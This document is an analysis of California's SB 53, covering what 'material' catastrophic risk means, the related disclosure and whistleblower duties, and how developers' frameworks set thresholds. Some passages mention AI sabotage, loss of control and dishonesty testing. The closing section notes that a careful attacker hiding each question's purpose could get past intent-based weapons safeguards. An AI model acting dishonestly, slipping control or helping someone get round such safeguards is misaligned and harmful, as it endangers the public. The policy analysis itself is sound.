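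A much lower bar would treat any more than trivial risk as material. This would give "material" the same sense as in "materially contribute", which excludes trivial contributions, and courts usually presume that a legislature uses a word consistently within a statute. But whether a probability is trivial depends on how bad the outcome would be. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a city is worth some thought, even though the same chance of losing an umbrella is not. Every event in SB 53's definition is a large disaster, so a developer that looked at probability alone would ignore the severity that made the Legislature care about these events.

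Weighing likelihood against magnitude makes more sense, so that a worse disaster becomes material at a lower probability. The Legislature's finding that developers should take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks" supports this approach. So does the Act's requirement that large frontier developers describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that one such standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people.

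Whether a risk is "material" seems to depend on severity as well as likelihood, though a developer might object that the definition already deals with severity by setting a minimum. That minimum covers both an attack that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills a million, and it would be odd to require the same probability for both.

Balancing probability against severity has a different weakness, because a large enough disaster can outweigh almost any improbability. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth equals eight expected deaths, yet nobody could tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. There must therefore be some minimum of evidence for a risk before the balancing begins, and the separate requirement that the risk be foreseeable supplies part of that minimum.

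Under the remaining reading, a risk is material only if the danger is meaningfully greater with the model than without it. This resembles the "marginal risk" approach that the Governor's working group recommended. However, the drafters wrote "materially increased" in the rule on deceptive models, where they meant an increase, but only "material risk" in the definition.

The comparison fits better with the words "materially contribute", which already let a developer exclude dangers that would be just as great without the model. The developer must still decide whether the remaining risk is material. Under the most convincing interpretation, the developer therefore first isolates the risk to which the model contributes, then weighs its likelihood against its magnitude.

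### Materiality in securities law

American courts have for decades balanced an event's likelihood against its magnitude when deciding what companies must tell investors. These cases interpret federal securities law, so they would not bind a court applying SB 53, but they are the most developed body of law on when an uncertain event is material.

The basic standard for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, arranged to acquire all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement omitted facts about National's influence over TSC and the value of the offer. An appeals court sided with Northway, holding that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider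 it important.

The Supreme Court rejected that test as too low. It worried that companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote, even if it would not change the vote.

"Substantial likelihood" refers to the chance that a reasonable person would care about the information, not the chance that a predicted event will happen. A reader of SB 53 could easily confuse the two.

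The U.S. Supreme Court considered when uncertain events are material in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). In 1976, Basic began merger talks with Combustion Engineering. It publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then accepted Combustion's offer in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks could not be material until the companies had agreed on the deal's price and structure.

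The Court refused to draw that line and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. It endorsed the reasoning of Judge Henry Friendly, who had written in an earlier case that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death", so merger talks could become material early even though most probably fail. The Court suggested judging probability by looking at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and the negotiations themselves. It suggested judging magnitude by the size of the companies and the premium that shareholders might receive.

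Three parts of this reasoning would apply well to SB 53. Friendly's point about a company's death applies even more strongly to the deaths of people. The kinds of evidence the Court listed have obvious counterparts in an AI company's test results, staff warnings and decisions by senior managers. Finally, when Basic's side argued that early disclosure could ruin a deal, the Court replied that a need for confidentiality does not make information less important. SB 53 deals with confidentiality separately, by letting developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so a finding's sensitivity is no reason to call the risk immaterial.

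The Supreme Court also held in *Basic* that denying insignificant merger talks does not make them material, because a statement's falsity does not make its subject important. The appeals court had ruled the opposite. By the same logic, a developer that wrongly announced that its model posed no danger would not turn a negligible risk into a material one.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court considered how strong the evidence of a danger must be. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue. The company had received a few reports of users losing their sense of smell. It publicly denied any link and forecast that its revenue would grow by at least 50%. When a television programme reported a study linking Zicam to loss of smell, Matrixx's share price fell from $13.40 to $9.94 in one day.

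Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant link, meaning a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce. The Court unanimously disagreed, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*. It treated statistical significance as relevant but not decisive, partly because such data are not always available. The Court still required "something more" than the existence of reports, which could come from their source, content and context.

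An AI company is often in Matrixx's position. It may see a model give dangerous help in 3 of 200 test runs and have too little data to say how often that would happen in real use. After *Matrixx*, a court would probably reject a fixed rule that such results are immaterial until the company can establish a reliable rate. It would consider who ran the tests, how dangerous the help was and whether anyone could repeat the result.

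Securities law has rough numerical conventions for how large an accounting error must be to count as material. WilmerHale cited lower-court decisions that dismissed errors of around 1% or 2% as immaterial, and others that used 5% as a starting point. These percentages measure an error's size relative to a company's finances, so they don't help determine how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to be material.

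### Important to whom?

In the securities cases, materiality always depends on what would matter to an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. SB 53 does not specify to whom a catastrophic risk must matter, and the choice of person affects how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to be material.

Judging materiality from the standpoint of the developer's own shareholders would make little sense. In *Basic*, the Court measured magnitude against "the totality of the company activity", so a loss that would ruin a small firm might be immaterial to a large one. If a court applied that test to SB 53, the same disaster would become less material as the developer grew richer, even though the Act places its heaviest duties on the richest developers.

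According to SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wanted to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and to give the government timely and accurate information. A reasonable adaptation of the securities test would therefore replace the investor with someone who decides how to prepare for or regulate these risks, such as an emergency official considering whether to stockpile vaccines or a legislator considering a stricter law. A risk would be material if that person would probably consider it important to the decision. No court has adopted this test for SB 53. It would favour a fairly low bar for likelihood, since officials routinely prepare for floods and earthquakes that are unlikely in any given year.

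Setting the bar too low would also have different consequences under SB 53 than in *TSC*, where the U.S. Supreme Court was concerned that a company could face very large liability for leaving out something minor. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and large developers disclose summaries of their assessments, so readers are less likely to be overwhelmed by trivial information. But a developer that had to investigate thousands of far-fetched scenarios could still miss the few that deserved attention.

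The securities cases also differ because investors sue over a fact missing from a statement, while SB 53's definition applies the word "material" to the risk itself. The cases more closely match the Act's separate ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. For the definition, they offer a way to reason about uncertain events but not a threshold that can be applied directly.

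### A worked example

The readings give different results for these three risks, whose figures are illustrative. The first is a cyberattack on hospitals that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year and would kill 60 people. The second is an engineered pandemic that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000. Neither danger would exist without the model. The third is a pandemic that would also kill 100,000 but could happen without the model, which raises its yearly chance from 1.0 to 1.1 in 10,000.

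Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year, which is the average annual toll over many years. This is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 for the hospital attack and 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 for the new pandemic risk. For the existing pandemic risk, the model adds 1 expected death per year, raising the total from 10 to 11.

| | Hospital attack | New pandemic risk | Existing pandemic risk, raised by the model |
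|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance attributable to the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Material if it must be more likely than not? | No | No | No |
| Material if it must be more than trivial? | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Material if likelihood is weighed against magnitude? | Only with a low cut-off | Very probably | Depends on the cut-off |
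| Material if the model must meaningfully increase the danger? | Yes | Yes | Unclear: a 10% rise, but a small absolute one |

The hospital attack is 100 times as likely as the new pandemic, but its expected death toll is about one-seventeenth as large. Only the new pandemic risk would count as material if the cut-off were 5 expected deaths per year, but all three risks would count if it were 0.5.

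The severity minimum is a good reason to prefer the lower cut-off of 0.5 expected deaths per year. With a cut-off of 10, an attack that killed 51 people would need a yearly chance of almost 20% before the risk counted as material. The Legislature probably would not have set the casualty figure at 50 if it had wanted to ignore such an attack until it was that likely. A cut-off of 0.5 would lower the required chance to about 1%. Expected deaths are only one way to measure magnitude, however. They leave out injuries and property damage, and a society might reasonably worry more about losing 100,000 people at once than over many years.

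The hardest of the three cases is the model that adds to an existing pandemic risk of 1 in 10,000. Its developer could truthfully describe the effect as a 10% increase or as an extra chance of 1 in 100,000. The absolute increase is more informative, because a risk that doubles from one in a billion to two in a billion is still tiny. But small additions can accumulate. If ten developers each released a model that added 1 in 100,000, together they would double the original risk, and each could say that its own share was immaterial.

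### Risk tolerances in other industries

Some industries already put numbers on acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a limit of less than one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. The paper converts this into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years, which assumes that a plane flies all 8,760 hours of the year. Engineers apply the limit to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so the total risk for an aircraft can be higher.

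Using this figure as a benchmark for AI gives very different results depending on whether the unit is one plane or a fleet. The illustrative pandemic risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 11 times the aviation limit, which makes it seem clearly unacceptable. If every crash killed 300 people and the limit covered the whole aircraft, it would allow about 0.003 expected deaths per plane per year, compared with 10 for the pandemic. But a fleet of 10,000 such planes in constant flight would have about 26 expected deaths per year, more than the pandemic risk. A frontier model with hundreds of millions of users is arguably more like a fleet than a single plane, but SB 53 does not specify which comparison to use.

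A second difficulty is that individual and societal risk can differ greatly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines individual risk as one person's annual probability of death and societal risk as the probability of an event with many fatalities. If the 100,000 pandemic victims were a random selection of California's 39 million residents, each resident's annual chance of dying would be about 1 in 3.9 million, even though the state would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 people. SB 53 concerns single incidents with many victims, so societal risk is the relevant measure, and a developer should not use the small individual figure to argue that the risk is immaterial.

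Even if the level of risk that society accepts were known exactly, it would not be the threshold for materiality. A risk is material if it is worth assessing and disclosing, which would surely be true of a risk above the accepted level but could also be true of one somewhat below it. For example, passengers accept the risk of flying, but regulators still investigate signs of dangerous faults.

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt numerical tolerances anyway. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers eventually express them as probability multiplied by severity, the same calculation as in the worked example. It notes that in aviation the FAA sets the tolerance, rather than the companies, and that no AI developer had explicitly set one when the paper appeared.

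*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap later that year. It gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework only implied one through its descriptions of dangerous capabilities. It recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a threshold be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion about a model. SB 53's "material" fails that test, because two experts could agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about which risks are material.

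### What evidence could support a number?

The FAA can check its limit against a long record of flights. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so a developer must estimate the risk from its components. In the simplest estimate, the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. One attempt per decade with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. A model could raise that figure by helping attackers succeed or by encouraging more people to try.

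*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on the first of these effects. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory during the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally help block dangerous requests.

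Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

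Other results were more favourable to the AI models. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The same statistical model gave a multiplier of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three central tasks.

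So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which means it does not prove that AI doesn't help. It is still useful evidence against very large effects on the average novice, and it showed that high scores on written biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. A developer that relied on those scores alone might overestimate its model's risk.

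The trial is much less informative about a rare catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of the 100,000-death pandemic is 1.0 in 10,000 without AI, and suppose, generously, that the multiplier for the three central tasks applies to the whole attack. Under the central estimate, AI would raise the chance to 1.32 in 10,000, adding about 3 expected deaths per year. The plausible range runs from 3 fewer expected deaths per year to more than 13 additional ones. The worked example's increase from 1.0 to 1.1 in 10,000, which adds 1 expected death per year, is well inside that range, so an experiment of this size could not detect it.

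The average novice may also be the wrong person to study, because a catastrophe needs only one successful attacker, who might have more training, more money or several years to work. The trial made the task easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work, but harder by allowing only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. The experiment also could not show whether access to AI makes more people attempt an attack.

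A larger trial would solve only part of the problem. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had failed, their true success rate could still have been nearly 4%. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive failures. No laboratory will run a trial that large, so the rest of the estimate has to come from expert judgment.

Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted the results poorly. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and their forecast for the AI group was about five times too high.

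This kind of uncertainty does not justify choosing the lowest estimate. Suppose half of a company's experts put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 100,000, and the company has no reason to trust one group more. The average is about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the higher estimate. If the company used only the lower estimate to assess materiality, it would understate the risk about fiftyfold.

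## Which duties depend on the phrase?

SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a catastrophic risk simply because it has found one. The duties arise from other facts, such as the developer's size, the release of a model, an assessment or a public statement. The qualifier therefore matters a great deal for some duties and hardly at all for others.

An invented example shows the differences. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue is about to release a frontier model. Its safety team tests whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The model usually refuses or makes mistakes, but in a few runs it corrects an error that would have stopped an amateur. The team estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that the model will contribute to an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The managers think this is too small to be material, but the scientist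 who led the tests disagrees.

| Duty | Who owes it | Must a catastrophic risk exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large frontier developers | No, but the framework must have called for an assessment |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | No, but there must be an assessment |
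| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Depends on the statement |
| Do not retaliate against an employee who reports a danger | All frontier developers | The employee must have reasonable cause to believe so |
| Do not retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of the Act | All frontier developers | Usually not |

The duty to report critical safety incidents has its own definitions and raises separate problems.

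### The framework

Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to have a framework even if none of its models is dangerous. The framework must apply to the company's frontier models, including those it considers harmless. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, some of which, such as protecting unreleased model weights from theft, do not depend on anyone finding a catastrophic risk.

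Where the list does mention catastrophic risk, its wording is mostly weaker than the definition's. The company must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it applies mitigations to address "the potential for" such risks and how it uses third parties to assess that potential.

A catastrophic risk is already a chance of harm, and the word "could" adds a second possibility. A capability that "could pose a catastrophic risk" is one that might turn out, on investigation, to create a foreseeable and material risk. The company must explain how it investigates this possibility even if it believes it has no material risk.

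The item on internal use lacks this softer wording and refers to "assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from the developer's own use of its models. A developer can't know whether such a risk exists without an assessment, which weakens any argument that it has nothing to describe until one does. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which counts against a reading that would let a developer skip the assessment.

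The qualifier still affects what goes into the framework. A company that considers a 1-in-5,000 risk immaterial might set its capability thresholds so high that the chemical-weapon result never reaches them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), goes further and describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

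The enacted text defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no such protocols would not meet that definition, so a company could not comply just by announcing that it does no assessments, although the word "whether" suggests that it could.

A company must follow the framework it publishes. Suppose it promises that outside chemists will repeat its tests whenever a model gives any expert-level help with a chemical weapon. It must then bring in the chemists even if every manager thinks the risk is trivial. If it instead promises outside tests only when it identifies a "material risk", the promise applies only when its managers judge the risk to be material. A framework written in terms of test results therefore leaves the company less discretion than one that repeats the statutory phrase.

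The company can change a promise it regrets making in its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The public can then criticize the change, but the Act does not require anyone to approve it.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains seven items, none of which depends on catastrophic risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

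Large frontier developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their frameworks. The invented company would have to include the chemical-weapon tests if its framework called for them, even though its managers consider the risk immaterial, because the Act requires the results of assessments and does not limit this to assessments that found a catastrophic risk.

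The duty depends on the framework, however. If nothing in the framework had called for the scientist's tests, this provision would not clearly require a summary. The framework also determines when the duty arises again, since it must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A company with only $200 million in revenue could run the same tests, get the same results and release the model without mentioning them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to basing duties on revenue in a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that small companies can also build powerful and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Their objection has some force here, because a developer's revenue doesn't affect how deadly a chemical weapon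 would be.

### Summaries of internal-use assessments

A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

The word "any" makes the duty broad once an assessment exists, but the provision does not require the developer to conduct one. Only the developer's framework can require that. The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal use, and the developer must follow it. A developer with a vague framework and few assessments would have little to send.

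A company might also argue, though weakly, that a study that found only an immaterial risk was not an assessment of "catastrophic risk". A doctor who assesses a patient's risk of cancer has made an assessment even if the risk turns out to be low. The Act's instructions to Cal OES also support counting such a study as an assessment, because they describe the submissions as summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". The Cal OES reporting page uses the same words.

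The same test results could lead to different conclusions about internal use and public release. According to Delaney and colleagues, staff at AI companies sometimes use versions of a model without the public version's safety filters. If the invented company keeps such a version, an employee who wanted to make a chemical weapon would face fewer refusals than a customer would, though far fewer people would have access. The company would therefore need to assess the risk from internal use separately from its 1-in-5,000 estimate for the public release.

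Timing can weaken the duty because a model could pass from first internal use to release between two summaries. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. That is less than half of a three-month reporting period. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, but the Act does not require this.

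The Act also does not specify what a summary must contain. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report on the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both by the model acting on its own and by a malicious employee. For the chemical-weapon finding, means would include how much the unfiltered model helps compared with public models, motive would include how the company vets its staff, and opportunity would include how many people can use the model and who monitors them. They present this as good practice beyond the legal minimum. A summary that gave only the managers' conclusion would be much less useful to the state.

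The public will not see these summaries. The September 2025 amendments replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential submission, and the Act exempts the summaries from public records requests. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The Act gives little detail about this verification for internal use. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

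### False and misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

The qualifier can decide a case under this rule. Suppose the invented company's website states, "Our model poses no catastrophic risk." To prove the statement false, the Attorney General would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and material. The company would reply that a risk of 1 in 5,000 is too small to be material, and the court would have to choose a threshold, because the Act does not set one.

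The company would have a weaker defense if it had written, "Our tests found no sign that the model can help make chemical weapons." The tests did find such signs, so the statement would be false however small the risk was. The company might argue that the statement was not "about catastrophic risk" if no risk met the definition, but denying a risk is still making a statement about it. If the company falsely claimed to block all questions about chemical weapons, that would be a statement about how it manages the risk.

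The word "materially" still excludes unimportant errors, such as reporting 210 test runs when there were 200. A true statement can also be misleading, for example if the company reported that the model usually refused to help but omitted the runs in which it corrected a dangerous mistake.

The rule exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the company must satisfy both conditions. A chief executive who sincerely called the model safe without reading the test results would have acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. A manager who had respectable evidence of safety but privately believed the scientist's warning would fail the good-faith condition.

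The exception gives more protection to judgments about materiality than to reports of what happened in a test. If the managers read the team's analysis, considered the scientist's objection and explained why they thought the risk immaterial, a court might well find their statement reasonable even if it disagreed. The managers would find it much harder to justify a false account of the results.

The Legislature added the exception in September 2025, and it applies only to the rule on false statements. A company that fails to run a test it promised in its framework cannot rely on the exception, even if the failure was an honest mistake.

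The rule covers only statements, so it does not require a developer to disclose anything. Smaller frontier developers, which do not have to publish assessments, can therefore often say nothing about a dangerous result, as long as they do not lie about it.

### Redactions

Large developers must publish more, but they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

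A company cannot redact information just because the risk is immaterial. A more serious finding may be easier to redact. If the chemical-weapon tests revealed exactly which error the model corrected, publishing that detail could help an attacker, so the company could remove it to protect public safety. It could not use the same reason to hide that it ran the tests, unless disclosing even that was dangerous.

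A company can also leave a detail out of a summary from the start, and the Act does not make clear whether that counts as a redaction the company must explain. If not, the rule against misleading statements would be the main limit on what the company could omit.

### Penalties

Breaking these rules can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The September amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million. Section 22757.15 covers failures to publish or transmit a compliant document, report an incident or follow the framework, and false or misleading statements. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer.

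The trade groups thought even the lower figure was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The enacted law gives no such period, but because the penalty depends on severity, a court should be able to impose a small one for a small error. The Act does not explain how to count violations. If the invented company repeated a false claim on its website, in its transparency report and in a speech, the Attorney General might count one violation or three.

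The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lied about its tests for chemical-weapon risks would break the Act but would not face this penalty. The Act preserves remedies under existing law, so the developer might still face a fraud or consumer protection case.

Under SB 53, a court can decide whether a company published its framework, followed it and described its risks honestly, but not whether the company was careless to release the model. The law contains no "duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic risk standard as creating one.

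### What employees may report

A company does not have to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that the law leaves such disclosures to employees. The whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code therefore matter most when managers and staff disagree about whether a risk is material.

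The new protection for reporting a danger applies only to a "covered employee," someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The scientist who led the chemical-weapon tests would almost certainly qualify, but an accountant who overheard the results would not. LawAI considers the boundary unclear and suggests a broad reading could cover many information-security staff. An outside contractor who ran the same tests would have no protection under these rules, because the September amendments removed contractors.

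An employee who makes a report must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk extends to smaller models but keeps the words "foreseeable and material", so the employee must consider whether the risk is foreseeable and material, and then whether the resulting danger is specific and substantial.

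The chemical-weapon danger is fairly specific, since the scientist can identify the model, the kind of weapon and the tests. It is harder to determine whether the danger is substantial. The managers could argue that "substantial" must require more than "material", since otherwise the additional words would be redundant. On that reading, a 1-in-5,000 risk might be material enough for the scientist to worry about but not substantial enough for the scientist to be protected when reporting it. The scientist could reply that the harm is so severe that even a small chance of it is substantial.

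New York's general whistleblower law uses almost the same phrase as SB 53, "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", but doesn't also require a catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, the New York law can cover significant harm to a single person. LawAI worries that SB 53's higher threshold, which is hard to calculate, will discourage employees from speaking up.

Some critics have overstated the problem. The statute requires reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, so the scientist could be wrong and still be protected, but Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute also protects reports that activities "pose" a danger, even if they have not hurt anyone. The newspaper reported that the law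 does not protect warnings made before harm occurs, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, but the scientist would be predicting one. The main difficulty is that an employee has to judge a vague threshold while risking their career.

Reporting a breach of the Act is often safer. A covered employee can do so under the new rules, and any employee can under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and most breaches do not depend on whether a risk is material. If the company skipped the outside tests it had promised, either the scientist or the accountant could report that without discussing the 1-in-5,000 estimate. The qualifier matters only if the alleged breach depends on it, as with the claim that the model "poses no catastrophic risk".

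The choice also affects whom the employee can report to. The new rules protect a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They do not list Cal OES, even though it receives the company's summaries. LawAI notes that the general law lets employees report violations to any government agency, including Cal OES. Neither law expressly protects reports to the press.

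If the company fired the scientist for making a protected report, the scientist could sue without waiting for the Attorney General. The scientist would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the scientist anyway for legitimate reasons.

Lawyers disagree about what the scientist could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over the available relief. The new section expressly provides for court orders and legal fees but does not mention damages. It preserves remedies under other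 laws, which may be the better basis for a damages claim. The state can also fine an employer for retaliation, but LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, one-hundredth of the maximum for breaking the disclosure rules.

The scientist might prefer to report inside the company first. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported concern may therefore use the channel, yet have no claim under the new rules if the company identifies and retaliates against them.

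The company must update the scientist each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the report and its response with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. After receiving the report, the company's leaders could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseen, though they could still argue that a 1-in-5,000 risk was immaterial.

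## How have developers turned the phrase into thresholds?

A company has to decide which test results are concerning before managers and scientists can argue over a 1-in-5,000 estimate. Large frontier developers publish much of that decision in their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all base their thresholds mainly on what a model can do. They describe dangerous abilities, test for them, and add safeguards or investigate further when a model seems to have them.

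### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* stays close to the Act's wording. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and uses "systemic risk" for anything either one covers. Its definition of that term includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", but OpenAI explains neither adjective. The definition gives the casualty figure as more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. This probably changes little, because OpenAI presents the figure as an example and elsewhere adopts the Act's definition.

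OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It will not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it gives no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, all four types of weapon named in the Act, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for national legislation, reuses "foreseeable and material" without defining either word.

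xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has moved away from both the phrase and numerical limits. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version written for SB 53, quoted the Act's definition in full. It kept "foreseeable and non-trivial" as the trigger for stronger safeguards, which suggests that xAI had a low bar in mind.

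The December version also had two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Neither number is the probability of a catastrophe. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, but that answer might not help anyone build a weapon.

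xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither the statutory definition nor the numerical limits. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to apply a safety margin, without giving figures. Its stronger safeguards for weapons apply when a user's prompts "demonstrate intent" to develop or use one. This test could miss a careful attacker who hides the purpose of each question, even though the conversation as a whole poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk.

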